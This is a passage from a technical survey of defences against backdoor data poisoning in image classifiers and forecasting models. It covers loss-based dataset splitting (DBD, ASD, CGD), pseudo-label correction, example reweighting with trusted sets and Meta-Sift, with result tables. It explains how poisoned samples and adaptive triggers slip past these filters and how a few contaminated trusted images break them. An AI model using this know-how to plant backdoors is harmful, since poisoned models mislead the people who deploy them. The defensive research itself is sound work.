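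The training step is a version of MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that blends random pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. As the loss, it uses cross-entropy for the clean pool and the squared difference between prediction and pseudo-label for the suspect pool. The squared difference has an upper limit, which restricts the damage a badly wrong pseudo-label can do.

### Two ways in for a backdoor

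Poison can enter the clean pool if the networks learn the trigger during the warm-up. Suppose the low-loss distribution contains 95% of the examples and has a mean and standard deviation of 0.3 each, while the high-loss distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The table uses the losses from the earlier softmax example to show what happens to a truck image with the trigger and the label "cat" as the trigger adds increasing amounts to the "cat" score.

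| Points the trigger adds to "cat" | Loss | $w$ | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.15 | 0.000 | Suspect |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.996 | Clean |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.9997 | Clean |

Once the poison is in the clean pool, label correction doesn't help, because the recorded label and the network's prediction are both "cat". Exchanging the pools doesn't help much either, since both networks have learned the same trigger. Ten epochs is also a long warm-up, since most attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* needed only two.

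Li and colleagues met a milder form of this problem with class-dependent noise, in which some dogs are labelled as cats and some deer as horses. With 40% noise of this kind, the networks fitted the wrong labels during the warm-up, most losses fell close to zero, and the mixture could no longer separate the groups. They responded by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out. This would probably help less against a backdoor, because the penalty lowers the network's confidence that a triggered truck is a "cat" but does not favour "truck" instead.

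The backdoor can also enter training through pseudo-labels. Suppose the filter has correctly put the triggered truck in the suspect pool, but the networks already respond a little to the trigger and give "cat" 0.6, "truck" 0.3 and the other eight classes 0.1 in total. Sharpening raises "cat" to 0.80 and lowers "truck" to 0.20, which largely restores the attacker's label after the defender removed it. If the probabilities of "cat" and "truck" had been reversed, sharpening would have strengthened the correct answer.

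In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues isolated this effect. They treated 20% of CIFAR-10 as labelled data, poisoned a tenth of it with a patch trigger, and trained a network on it. They then used only the backdoored network's pseudo-labels, and none of the recorded labels, for further training.

| Images that received pseudo-labels | Clean accuracy | ASR |
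|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 81.45% | 100% |
| Unlabelled images, all clean | 80.06% | 0.81% |
| Unlabelled images, 10% with trigger | 72.22% | 100% |
| Clean unlabelled images plus the poisoned labelled set | 81.25% | 99.98% |

Training on a backdoored network's labels can thus produce a clean network, provided that none of the labeled images contains the trigger. A defender who splits a poisoned dataset can't meet that condition, because the split is meant to put the triggered images in the suspect pool. In the running example, if a perfect filter put half the data in the suspect pool, 2,500 of the pool's 25,000 images would contain the trigger, the same 10% share that preserved the backdoor in this experiment.

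Pal and colleagues tried to hide the trigger from the network before it assigned pseudo-labels to the labelled set. They cropped each image to half, enlarged that half and turned it upside down. When 1% of the unlabelled images carried the trigger, the ASR fell from 100% to between 2% and 5%. When 10% carried it, the ASR was still 75.02% for a grey patch and 50.90% for a coloured one. Clean accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in these tests because upside-down fragments are hard to classify even without a trigger.

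### DBD's loss filter

DBD, the defence of Huang and colleagues, is designed to keep the scoring model from responding to the trigger. It learns image features without labels, freezes them, and trains only the network's final layer on the recorded labels. A triggered truck lies among other trucks in these features, so its label "cat" has a high loss, which noisy-label methods can use to flag the label as suspect.

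DBD trains the final layer for ten epochs with symmetric cross-entropy, which widens the gap between the losses of poisoned and clean images. It then puts the half of the dataset with the lowest loss in the clean pool. On CIFAR-10, the 25,000-image pool contained only 8 of the 2,500 BadNets poisons, 6 of the blended ones and 38 of the WaNet ones.

The filter's task is easier because it selects only half the data as clean. Under the label-consistent attack, which poisons a quarter of the target class, only 33% to 43% of the highest-loss images in that class were poisoned, so the filter was not much better than chance at detecting them. Yet only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images reached the clean pool, because an above-average loss was enough to keep an image out.

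In the last stage, DBD trains the whole network with MixMatch and recomputes the split after every epoch. Results for the blended attack show what each part contributes:

| Version of DBD | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, ordinary cross-entropy | 81.85% | 12.19% |
| Final layer only, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.30% | 6.24% |
| The same, then tuned on the clean pool alone | 78.78% | 3.70% |
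| Full method, with the suspect pool as unlabelled data | 92.18% | 1.73% |
| Full method, but features learned with labels | 93.47% | 99.93% |

The robust loss halved the ASR here but made almost no difference against BadNets (5.20% and 5.12%). The choice of robust loss also seems unimportant. When Huang and colleagues replaced symmetric cross-entropy with either generalised cross-entropy or APL, another noisy-label loss, the ASR stayed between 0.14% and 1.51% for all four attacks. Learning the features from the poisoned labels had a much larger effect, and the same filter and semi-supervised training then failed completely (last row).

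Pal and colleagues used label-free features to sort the images into ten clusters, then relabelled every image with the most common recorded label in its cluster. In the running example, a cluster containing all the trucks would have about 278 images labelled "cat" and 4,722 labelled "truck", so the method would label them all "truck". After further self-training, the ASR was 0.92%. Clean accuracy was only 71.95%, compared with 81.65% for the starting network, presumably because real clusters don't match the classes so neatly. They tested this version against a single patch attack.

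### ASD: growing a clean pool from 100 images

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a defence called ASD in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. It needs ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. At first, the clean pool contains only these seed images, and the suspect pool contains the whole dataset without its labels. A new network trains on both pools with MixMatch, and it never trains on a trigger paired with the attacker's label unless poison enters the clean pool. DivideMix, by contrast, trains its networks on every poisoned label during the warm-up.

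The pool grows in three stages:

1. For the first 60 epochs, ASD adds the lowest-loss images of each class. The number rises by ten per class every five epochs, so the pool reaches only about 1,200 images.
2. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the clean pool is the 50% of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. From epoch 90 to epoch 120, the clean pool is the 50% of the dataset whose loss would fall least if the network trained briefly on the recorded labels.

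ASD recomputes the split in every epoch, so a poisoned image that gets into the clean pool can be removed later. The loss in all three stages is symmetric cross-entropy.

The first stage selects examples class by class because a small pool could otherwise fill up with the easiest classes. In Gao and colleagues' tests, accuracy collapsed when they ignored class in this stage. The second stage has to ignore class because a class-by-class rule could accept many poisoned examples from the target class. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the running example would have 10,000 poisoned "cats" and 5,000 real ones. A rule that took the best half of each class would then accept 7,500 "cats", at least 2,500 of them poisoned, even if it ranked every real cat first. When Gao and colleagues kept the class-by-class rule in the second stage, BadNets at this rate broke the defence.

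Growing the pool slowly is also essential. When the pool grew faster in the first stage, clean accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned images entered the pool and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. Without the first stage, the initial split was close to random and the defence failed.

### Splitting by loss reduction

After two stages, most clean images have a loss near zero and the poisoned ones have a high loss. Hard clean examples also have a high loss, so they stay in the suspect pool and the network never learns from their labels. When Gao and colleagues left out the third stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

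The third stage separates hard clean examples from poison by how fast the network can learn them. In each epoch, ASD copies the current network and trains the copy for one epoch on the full dataset with all its recorded labels, updating only the later layers. It compares each image's loss before and after this training, uses the result to split the data, and throws the copy away. The real network never trains on the suspect labels.

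Consider three images, with invented probabilities for the recorded label:

| Training example | Before: $p$ | Before: loss | After: $p$ | After: loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck, labelled "truck" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Unusual truck, labelled "truck" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| Triggered truck, labelled "cat" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.89 |

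The unusual truck and the poison start with exactly the same loss, so no threshold on loss could separate them. One epoch barely helps the copy with the unusual truck, because few other images look like it. The same epoch contains 2,500 images with the square and the label "cat", and the poison's loss collapses. (The table uses ordinary cross-entropy for simplicity. Symmetric cross-entropy, with the weights given earlier, leads to reductions of 0.08, 0.21 and 4.23, in the same order.)

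ASD thus uses both conflicting observations about learning order. Its first two stages look for poison among the high-loss examples, as Shen and Sanghavi did. The third relies on the finding in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that networks learn poisoned examples quickly, but measures this speed starting from a network that hasn't yet learned the trigger.

If the copy trains for several epochs, it also learns the hard clean examples, which then look like poison, and clean accuracy falls. When the poisoning rate is only 1%, updating all of the copy's layers shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean images, and more poison gets into the clean pool. This fits the evidence that networks learn a backdoor more slowly when poison is rare. With its default settings, ASD still kept the ASR below 4% at the 1% rate for the three attacks tested.

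### Results, cost and an adaptive attacker

Gao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 5% for the dirty-label attacks and 2.5% for the label-consistent one. These are the averages:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 99.4% | – |
| ABL | 88.7% | 2.1% | 53 minutes |
| DBD | 91.5% | 17.0% | 12.7 hours |
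| ASD | 93.3% | 1.1% | 2.8 hours |

The researchers searched for ABL's best setting against each attack, which a real defender couldn't do, but kept ASD's settings the same throughout. Despite this advantage, unlearning lowered ABL's clean accuracy to 84.1% under WaNet and 82.7% under an attack that uses reflections as triggers.

DBD's average combines an ASR below 1% for five attacks with an ASR of 100% for the sixth, the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. Gao and colleagues blame the ten epochs in which DBD trains its final layer on all the recorded labels, since this can plant the backdoor before the filter runs. They report that the rate at which poison entered the clean pool peaked at 9.2% for DBD under this attack, against 1.1% for ASD. Even if the 9.2% is a share of the 2,500 poisoned images and not of the whole pool, that is 230 images, close to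 the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in Shen and Sanghavi's experiments.

DBD can be trained in much less than 12.7 hours. Almost two-thirds of that time went on 1,000 epochs of label-free feature learning, but Huang and colleagues found that 100 epochs were enough, which would cut the total to a little over five hours. Gao and colleagues also sped DBD up by replacing its loss filter with ASD's third-stage split. The semi-supervised stage then needed 25 epochs instead of 190, with clean accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 4%.

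An attacker who knows about ASD would try to make poisoned and clean images equally quick to learn. Gao and colleagues simulated this by training a clean network and optimising a trigger that covers the whole image, so that poisoned images had small gradients on that network and clean images had large ones. The ASR was 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. In a similar test, the strongest version of the trigger defeated both ABL and DBD, with an ASR above 99%. ASD probably succeeded because the attacker optimised the trigger on a different network from the one ASD trains, and ASD's network keeps changing. An attacker who optimised the trigger across many stages of a simulated ASD run might do better.

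### How clean the seeds must be

ASD's main extra requirement is the 100 seeds. Gao and colleagues replaced some of them with poisoned images and measured the ASR:

| Poisoned seeds out of 100 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
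| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

The defence tolerates three poisoned seeds, but with more it fails completely against two of the four attacks. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, as it was still 93.1% when the ASR of the blended attack was 99.9%. The abrupt rise in ASR is probably due to feedback. Once the network responds to the trigger, other poisoned images have a low loss, enter the clean pool and strengthen the response.

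A careless defender could easily end up with four poisoned seeds out of 100. In the running example, a third of the images labelled "cat" are poisoned, so someone who picked ten of them at random as seeds would get four or more poisoned ones about 44% of the time. Someone who checked the seeds would notice a truck labelled "cat", but clean-label poison would be harder to spot.

Too few seeds can also cause failure. With ten seeds, one per class, the ASR was 99.1% for the blended attack and 99.7% for WaNet. With 50, it fell to 10.4% and 6.2%. A defender with no trusted images from the dataset itself can start with clean images from another dataset. Gao and colleagues used 100 clean ImageNet images to prepare the network before running ASD on CIFAR-10. The ASR was between 2.4% and 3.5%, and clean accuracy was above 92%.

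### Correcting pseudo-labels with a sacrificed network

The method Zhu, Wang and colleagues propose in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* needs no trusted images. They deliberately let one network, the victim, learn the backdoor, then use that network to protect a second one, the beneficiary.

The victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. After that, it trains only on images for which its predictions have low entropy, where the entropy of a prediction is

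$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If the victim model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 on a triggered truck and spreads the rest evenly over the nine other classes, the entropy is 0.14. If it is completely uncertain about an image and gives every class 0.1, the entropy is 2.30. Poisoned images reach low entropy first, so the victim trains on more and more poisoned images and few clean ones. The low-entropy images form the suspect pool, and the beneficiary model trains on the others.

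Entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label, so the filter misses accidental labelling errors. A truck that an annotator mislabelled has high entropy early on, like any other truck, and goes into the clean pool with its wrong label. The method therefore targets backdoors but no longer serves the original purpose of noisy-label filtering.

After 100 epochs, the beneficiary starts assigning pseudo-labels to the suspect pool. A partly backdoored beneficiary might label triggered trucks "cat", so the method subtracts the victim's prediction from each pseudo-label and sets negative values to zero. Suppose the pseudo-label for a triggered truck is "cat" with a weight of 1, and the victim gives "cat" 0.98. Only 0.02 remains, so the image has almost no influence on training. If the pseudo-label is "truck" and the victim gives "truck" 0.01, the correct label keeps a weight of 0.99.

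The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate as the researchers added each part. The second row adds a form of image mixing that blends the regions the network relies on most, which often contain the trigger.

| Training of the beneficiary | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pool only | 10.01% | 90.97% | 93.04% | 2.70% |
| + image mixing | 0.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% | 2.09% |
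| + pseudo-labels for the suspect pool | 1.21% | 1.23% | 28.79% | 3.29% |
| + subtraction in the suspect pool | 1.00% | 0.61% | 1.43% | 1.06% |
| + subtraction in both pools | 0.62% | 0.54% | 1.13% | 1.01% |

Plain pseudo-labels slightly strengthened the BadNets and label-consistent backdoors, as expected from the leakage argument, but nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor. The beneficiary evidently assigned most WaNet images their true class, even though its own ASR was then about 25%. Pseudo-labels from a partly backdoored network can therefore remove a backdoor, while those from a fully backdoored network preserved it in the self-training pilot. Against the input-aware attack, where the beneficiary began with an ASR of 50%, the subtraction was decisive.

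### Labels from outside the dataset

A model that has never seen the poisoned dataset can't have learned its trigger. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without further training. Their defence, CGD, also uses a suspicious model, trained normally on the poisoned data, and scores every image in two ways:

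- the loss of the recorded label under CLIP, which is high if the label doesn't match the picture
- the loss of the recorded label under the suspicious model after five epochs, which is unusually low if a trigger has made the image easy to learn

CGD flags an image if either score is extreme and puts it in the clean pool only if neither is. An image of a truck with a trigger and the label "cat" fails the CLIP test, while a real cat with a trigger passes it but may fail the other test. The defence therefore checks both ends of the loss ranking, using a suitable scoring model for each. CGD then trains the suspicious model on the clean pool. For the flagged images, it uses gradient ascent to unlearn the recorded labels and trains the model to copy CLIP's predictions.

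Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the average ASR was 0.2% and clean accuracy was 93.2%. The procedure took less than three minutes, starting from a model the defender had already trained. It also worked when CLIP itself contained a backdoor, and when Xu and colleagues used a version of CLIP with only 7.5% accuracy, where the ASR was 0.7%. A model that weak can't supply many correct labels, so the low-loss test and the unlearning probably account for much of the defense's success.

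The earlier defences look much worse in the same experiments. The average ASR against ASD was 45.7%, compared with 1.1% in ASD's own paper. Much of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. On five attacks used in both papers, the average was 9.2% in the new experiments and 1.3% in the original ones. ASD failed mainly on attacks that its designers hadn't tried, including SIG, where the ASR was 99.5%.

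SIG adds stripes to correctly labelled images, so a network that recognises cats gives a low loss to a cat image with the stripes added. ASD's second stage therefore puts the image in the clean pool. The image also passes the third stage, because its loss is already low and can fall only a little during the brief extra training. ASD did stop the label-consistent attack, whose distorted images have a higher loss, so success against one clean-label attack is weak evidence of success against another.

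DBD's results vary even for the same attack. The table compares its ASR on CIFAR-10 in four papers.

| Tested by | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, who designed DBD | 1.73% | 0.39% | – | 0.01% |
| Gao and colleagues, for ASD | 0.7% | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, for the victim and beneficiary method | 3.78% | 0.11% | 17.56% | 91.08% |
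| Xu and colleagues, for CGD | 100% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The third row used a poisoning rate of 10% and the others mostly 5%, and other settings, such as trigger strength, may also differ. Still, most entries are either below 4% or above 90%, and which attack succeeds varies between papers. Feedback would produce this pattern. A few poisoned examples in the clean pool may disappear at the next split, or they may make the network respond to the trigger, which lets more poisoned examples into the pool and corrupts the pseudo-labels. Small initial differences could then determine the outcome. None of the papers tested this explanation, but it suggests that one successful run is weak evidence for a defence of this kind.

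### Splitting by channel in forecasting

Splitting becomes harder when the data have no class labels. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) study models that forecast many related series at once, such as readings from a network of traffic sensors. Each series is called a channel. A training example pairs a window of past values, the input, with a window of future values, which takes the place of the label. The attacker replaces a short stretch of some channels with a trigger, and the values after it with a chosen pattern, so that the trigger later causes a false forecast.

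Loss is a poor way to identify poisoned windows here. In tests, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within the first few epochs, and ABL gave almost no protection. The losses may have become similar partly because the windows overlap. With 12 past and 12 future steps, each altered value appears in 24 different windows, many of which contain only part of the trigger or the pattern.

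A second difficulty is that the attacker altered only 30% of the channels. A score for the whole window mostly reflects the other 70%, and a defender who rejects the window loses those clean channels too. TimeGuard therefore builds its clean pool from individual channels at particular times. It chooses the first entries by how the model learns them and by their structure over time. It then gradually adds entries with low loss, using a distance term that makes windows closely related to poisoned ones less likely to be added.

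The table gives average errors on traffic data for three forecasting models. For triggered inputs, the error is the distance from the attacker's chosen pattern, so a higher value is better.

| Defence | Fixed trigger: clean error | Fixed trigger: distance from attacker's pattern | Adaptive trigger: clean error | Adaptive trigger: distance from attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63 | 17.77 | 17.61 | 14.20 |
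| ABL | 19.64 | 19.10 | 18.76 | 14.48 |
| TimeGuard | 17.93 | 104.68 | 18.05 | 39.30 |

TimeGuard moved the forecasts well away from the attacker's pattern and raised the clean error by less than 3%. The effect was weaker when a separate network generated a new trigger for each window (last column). A forecast can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong, so this distance is an incomplete measure of success. Nguyen and colleagues partly account for this by combining the distance with the clean error in a single score, which gives a lower rating to a defence that merely makes the model worse at forecasting.

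## Reweighting examples with a small trusted set

ASD uses its 100 trusted images to start a clean pool, and every other example is then either in the pool or out of it. A defender can also use trusted images throughout training to decide how much weight to give each untrusted example. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for label noise and for datasets in which some classes are rare. It defines the best weights as those that produce the lowest loss on the trusted set. The method makes no assumption about whether bad examples have high or low loss.

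### Weighting by gradient agreement

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of training example $i$ and $L_v$ the average loss on the trusted set. The defender wants the weights that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0} L_v(\theta^*(w)), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

An exact solution would require training a new network for every set of weights under consideration. Ren and colleagues approximate it with one trial update per batch. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss, $g_v$ the gradient of the trusted loss, and $\alpha$ the step size. If example $i$ has weight $\varepsilon_i$, the trial update is

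$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, g_i.$$

Differentiating the trusted loss after this update, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_v(\hat\theta)}{\partial \varepsilon_i} = -\alpha\, g_v \cdot g_i.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and giving the example more weight lowers the trusted loss. If they point in opposite directions, more weight raises the trusted loss. The method therefore sets negative products to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

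$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\, g_v \cdot g_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, g_v \cdot g_j)}.$$

It then makes the real update with these weights. If no product in the batch is positive, every weight is zero. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random and 1,000 trusted images, the method reached 86.92% test accuracy, compared with 67.97% for ordinary training. However, random weights reached 86.06% without any trusted images, so the gradient comparison added little. It helped much more when all the wrong labels were the same class, as they are in a dirty-label attack. With 40% of labels changed to one class and ten trusted images per class, accuracy was 59.54% for ordinary training, 69.51% for random weights and 86.73% for reweighting. In tests with this kind of noise, cutting the trusted set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using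 more than 100 did not improve it further.

Ren and colleagues also proved that the loss on the trusted set never rises if the training steps are small enough. This doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trusted images contain no trigger. Their loss can keep falling while the network learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

### A two-feature example

A logistic regression classifier with two input features shows which poisons the method can catch. The first feature is $1$ if the image shows a truck and $-1$ if it shows a cat. The second is $1$ if the image contains the trigger and $0$ if not. Label 0 means "truck" and label 1 means "cat", the attacker's target class. The gradient of an example's loss is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "cat". Before training, $p = 0.5$ for every image.

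The trusted set is a single truck without a trigger, $x = (1, 0)$ with label 0, so its gradient is $(0.5 - 0)(1, 0) = (0.5, 0)$. The training batch contains three images:

| Training example | Features | Label | Gradient | Product with trusted gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | $(-1, 0)$ | 1 | $(0.5, 0)$ | $0.25$ | 0.5 |
| Dirty-label poison | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | $(-0.5, -0.5)$ | $-0.25$ | 0 |
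| Clean-label poison | $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $0.25$ | 0.5 |

The method rejects the dirty-label poison because its label contradicts its content, but it gives the clean-label poison the same example weight as the clean cat. The clean-label poison's weighted gradient on the trigger feature is $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$, so the update raises the model's weight on the trigger towards "cat" by $0.25\alpha$, and the backdoor begins to form.

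The trigger has no effect on the products because the trusted gradient is zero in that coordinate. Even if an attacker made the trigger a hundred times stronger, the weights in the table would stay the same. Adding more trusted images doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger.

Clean-label poison is often distorted, which may expose it. If the distortion weakens the cat's content from $-1$ to $-0.2$, the product falls to $0.05$, a fifth of the clean cat's. If the distorted image looks slightly more like a truck, with content $0.2$, the product is $-0.05$ and the weight is zero. SIG's striped cats stay recognisable, so they would probably keep most of their weight.

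With dirty-label poison too, the defender has to start reweighting before the network learns the backdoor. Suppose the classifier has already learned the trigger and gives the poisoned truck a probability of 0.98 for "cat". The poison's gradient is then only $(-0.02, -0.02)$. With the trusted gradient unchanged, the product is $-0.01$, so the poisoned example still gets zero weight. But the backdoor remains, because no clean example lowers the classifier's weight on the trigger.

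In a deep network, the trigger and the content share many weights, so trusted images may provide some information about the trigger. At each layer, the gradient product depends on the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer and the similarity of their error signals. A poisoned example that the network has already fitted still has almost no gradient, so chance variation between batches could determine whether its product is positive. If the rest of the batch is also well fitted, the rescaling could turn a tiny positive product into a substantial weight.

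### A learned function from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a single function $V(\ell; \Theta)$ that maps an example's loss $\ell$ to a weight between 0 and 1. The function is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units and parameters $\Theta$.

Earlier methods fixed the shape of this function in advance. Noisy-label methods give less weight to examples with high loss, while methods for rare classes often give them more. Meta-Weight-Net learns the shape from the trusted set. For each batch, it makes a trial update of the classifier, adjusts $\Theta$ to reduce the trusted loss after that update, and then updates the classifier with the new weights. The adjustment to $\Theta$ is proportional to

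$$\sum_j (g_v \cdot g_j)\, \frac{\partial V(\ell_j; \Theta)}{\partial \Theta}.$$

This is the same gradient comparison as before, except that each example now changes the weight of every example with a similar loss.

With 40% random label errors on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net learned to give less weight to examples with higher loss, as a noisy-label researcher would have chosen to do. On a million clothing photographs labelled from sellers' descriptions, the weight first rose with loss and then fell, so moderately hard examples counted more than the easiest ones and those with probable label errors. At the 40% error rate on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net used 1,000 trusted images and reached 89.27% accuracy, compared with 86.92% for the method of Ren and colleagues and 74.81% for co-teaching. Its weights also fluctuated less during training than those of Ren and colleagues' method.

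A weighting function that depends only on loss gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss. Once the classifier has learned the trigger, a triggered truck labelled "cat" and an ordinary truck labelled "truck" can both have a loss of 0.02, so no choice of $\Theta$ can keep the ordinary truck and reject the triggered one.

In the two-feature example, suppose a clean cat and a dirty-label poison share a weight because both have a probability of 0.98 for their recorded labels. Their gradients' dot products with the trusted gradient $(0.5, 0)$ are $0.01$ and $-0.01$, so they push the shared weight in opposite directions with equal strength, and the larger group determines which way it moves. In the running example, clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1, so the weight for low-loss examples goes up, including for the poison. Individual weights avoid this problem because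 they can be zero for the poison and positive for the cat.

*CMW-Net* (2022) extends Meta-Weight-Net by making the weighting function depend on class as well as loss. This could help if poison is concentrated in one class, since the function could weight low-loss "cats" differently from low-loss "trucks". It would still give poisoned "cats" the same weight as real ones with the same loss.

### Contaminated trusted sets

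All of these methods assume that the trusted set is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when it isn't. They tested Meta-Weight-Net on ordinary label noise rather than a backdoor, changing 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and giving the method 100 trusted images. Its accuracy was 91.18% when all the trusted labels were correct and 81.84% when 20 were wrong, still well above the 69.99% for ordinary training.

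Their backdoor tests covered four other tools, which were much more sensitive. The frequency detector checks an image's frequencies for traces of a trigger. MNTD predicts whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to ignore it.

| Tool | Poisoned examples in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
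|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison detected | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |

Meta-Weight-Net's tolerance of wrong labels doesn't show that reweighting would tolerate triggered images in the trusted set. In the two-feature example, suppose a fraction $k$ of the trusted set consists of dirty-label poison. Before training, the average trusted gradient is $\big(0.5(1 - 2k),\, -0.5k\big)$, and its product with the gradient of a poisoned training example is

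$$-0.25\,(1 - 3k).$$

The poison gets a positive weight only if more than a third of the trusted set is poisoned. Now suppose the classifier has learned the content but not the trigger, and assigns probability 0.95 to the correct label of every clean image. Each clean trusted image contributes a gradient of 0.05 on the content feature, while each poisoned one contributes $-0.95$ on both features. The product is positive when $k$ exceeds $0.05/1.95 \approx 2.6\%$, so three poisoned images in a trusted set of 100 are enough. This is close to the four poisoned seeds that broke ASD, but the mechanisms differ and the agreement may be a coincidence.

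### Checking the trusted set by hand

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a defender can avoid contamination by having people inspect the images. They hired 48 workers from three data-labelling companies and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 10% of each set with a different attack. Three workers checked each set, looking at each image with its label and judging whether it was clean.

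The workers missed 8.3% of the images where only the label was wrong, and 10.8% of dirty-label poisons. They missed more than 86% of poisons from attacks that changed images but kept their labels, while marking a random 10% of images as poisoned would miss about 90%. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger photographs.

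In the running example, inspection by a worker with average error rates would leave about 5.6% of the accepted "cats" poisoned, down from a third. A trusted set with ten of these "cats" would contain at least one poison about 44% of the time, and one could be enough to defeat the frequency detector. The set would almost never contain four poisons, so ASD should be safe.

Clean-label poison is harder to keep out of the trusted set. If the attacker has poisoned a quarter of the images that really show cats, inspection lowers the poisoned share of accepted cat images only from 25% to 24%. Ten accepted cat images would include four or more poisoned ones about one time in five.

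### Finding a clean subset without trusted data

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which adapts reweighting to select a trusted set automatically from the poisoned data. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. So instead of minimizing the loss on trusted data, Meta-Sift looks for a split of the dataset such that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other.

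Let $V$ be a loss-to-weight function like the one in Meta-Weight-Net, with parameters $\psi$. A weight near 1 puts an example in the training part, and a weight near 0 puts it in the part left out. The two-level problem is

$$\max_{\psi} \sum_i \big(1 - V(\ell_i(\theta^*); \psi)\big)\, \ell_i(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i V(\ell_i(\theta); \psi)\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

The first part assigns high weights to some examples, choosing them to make the classifier's loss on the other examples as large as possible. The second part trains the classifier on the examples with high weights. Zeng and colleagues assume that fewer than half the examples in each class are poisoned. Otherwise, the poisoned images could look like the normal data and the clean ones like exceptions.

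The procedure is short:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one epoch, with every weight equal to 1.
2. During a second epoch, make a trial update for each batch, adjust $\psi$, and then update the classifier with the new weights. To save time, the adjustment uses gradients from only some of the later layers.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 from different random starts, to get five classifiers with their own weighting functions.
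4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, using different changes for each classifier, and compute the weight of every image.
5. Average the five weights and keep the images with the highest average in each class.

The fourth and fifth steps greatly increase the number of images that can be selected without including poison. With BadNets poison on 5% of CIFAR-10, the largest subset that contained no poison had 280 images without the random changes and about 5,000 with a good combination of them. Using one classifier instead of five reduced the size of this subset from 5,170 to 1,550. The random changes probably help because cropping or flipping an image can remove or move a small trigger, so a poisoned image rarely gets a high weight in every version.

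### How clean the subsets are

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under 12 attacks, including wrong labels alone, dirty-label poison and clean-label poison. None of the selected sets contained a bad example. The result was the same on traffic signs, celebrity photographs and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. It also held on CIFAR-10 when the attacker altered 1% or 40% of the target class.

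They compared this with loss scanning, which uses the signal from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and treats the images with the highest loss after five epochs as clean. The table gives the approximate number of bad examples among the 1,000 selected CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Random selection | Loss scanning | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all labels wrong at random | 200 | 902 | 0 |
| One class partly mislabelled as another | 17 | 31 | 0 |
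| BadNets | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Blended | 33 | 53 | 0 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 10 | 8 | 0 |

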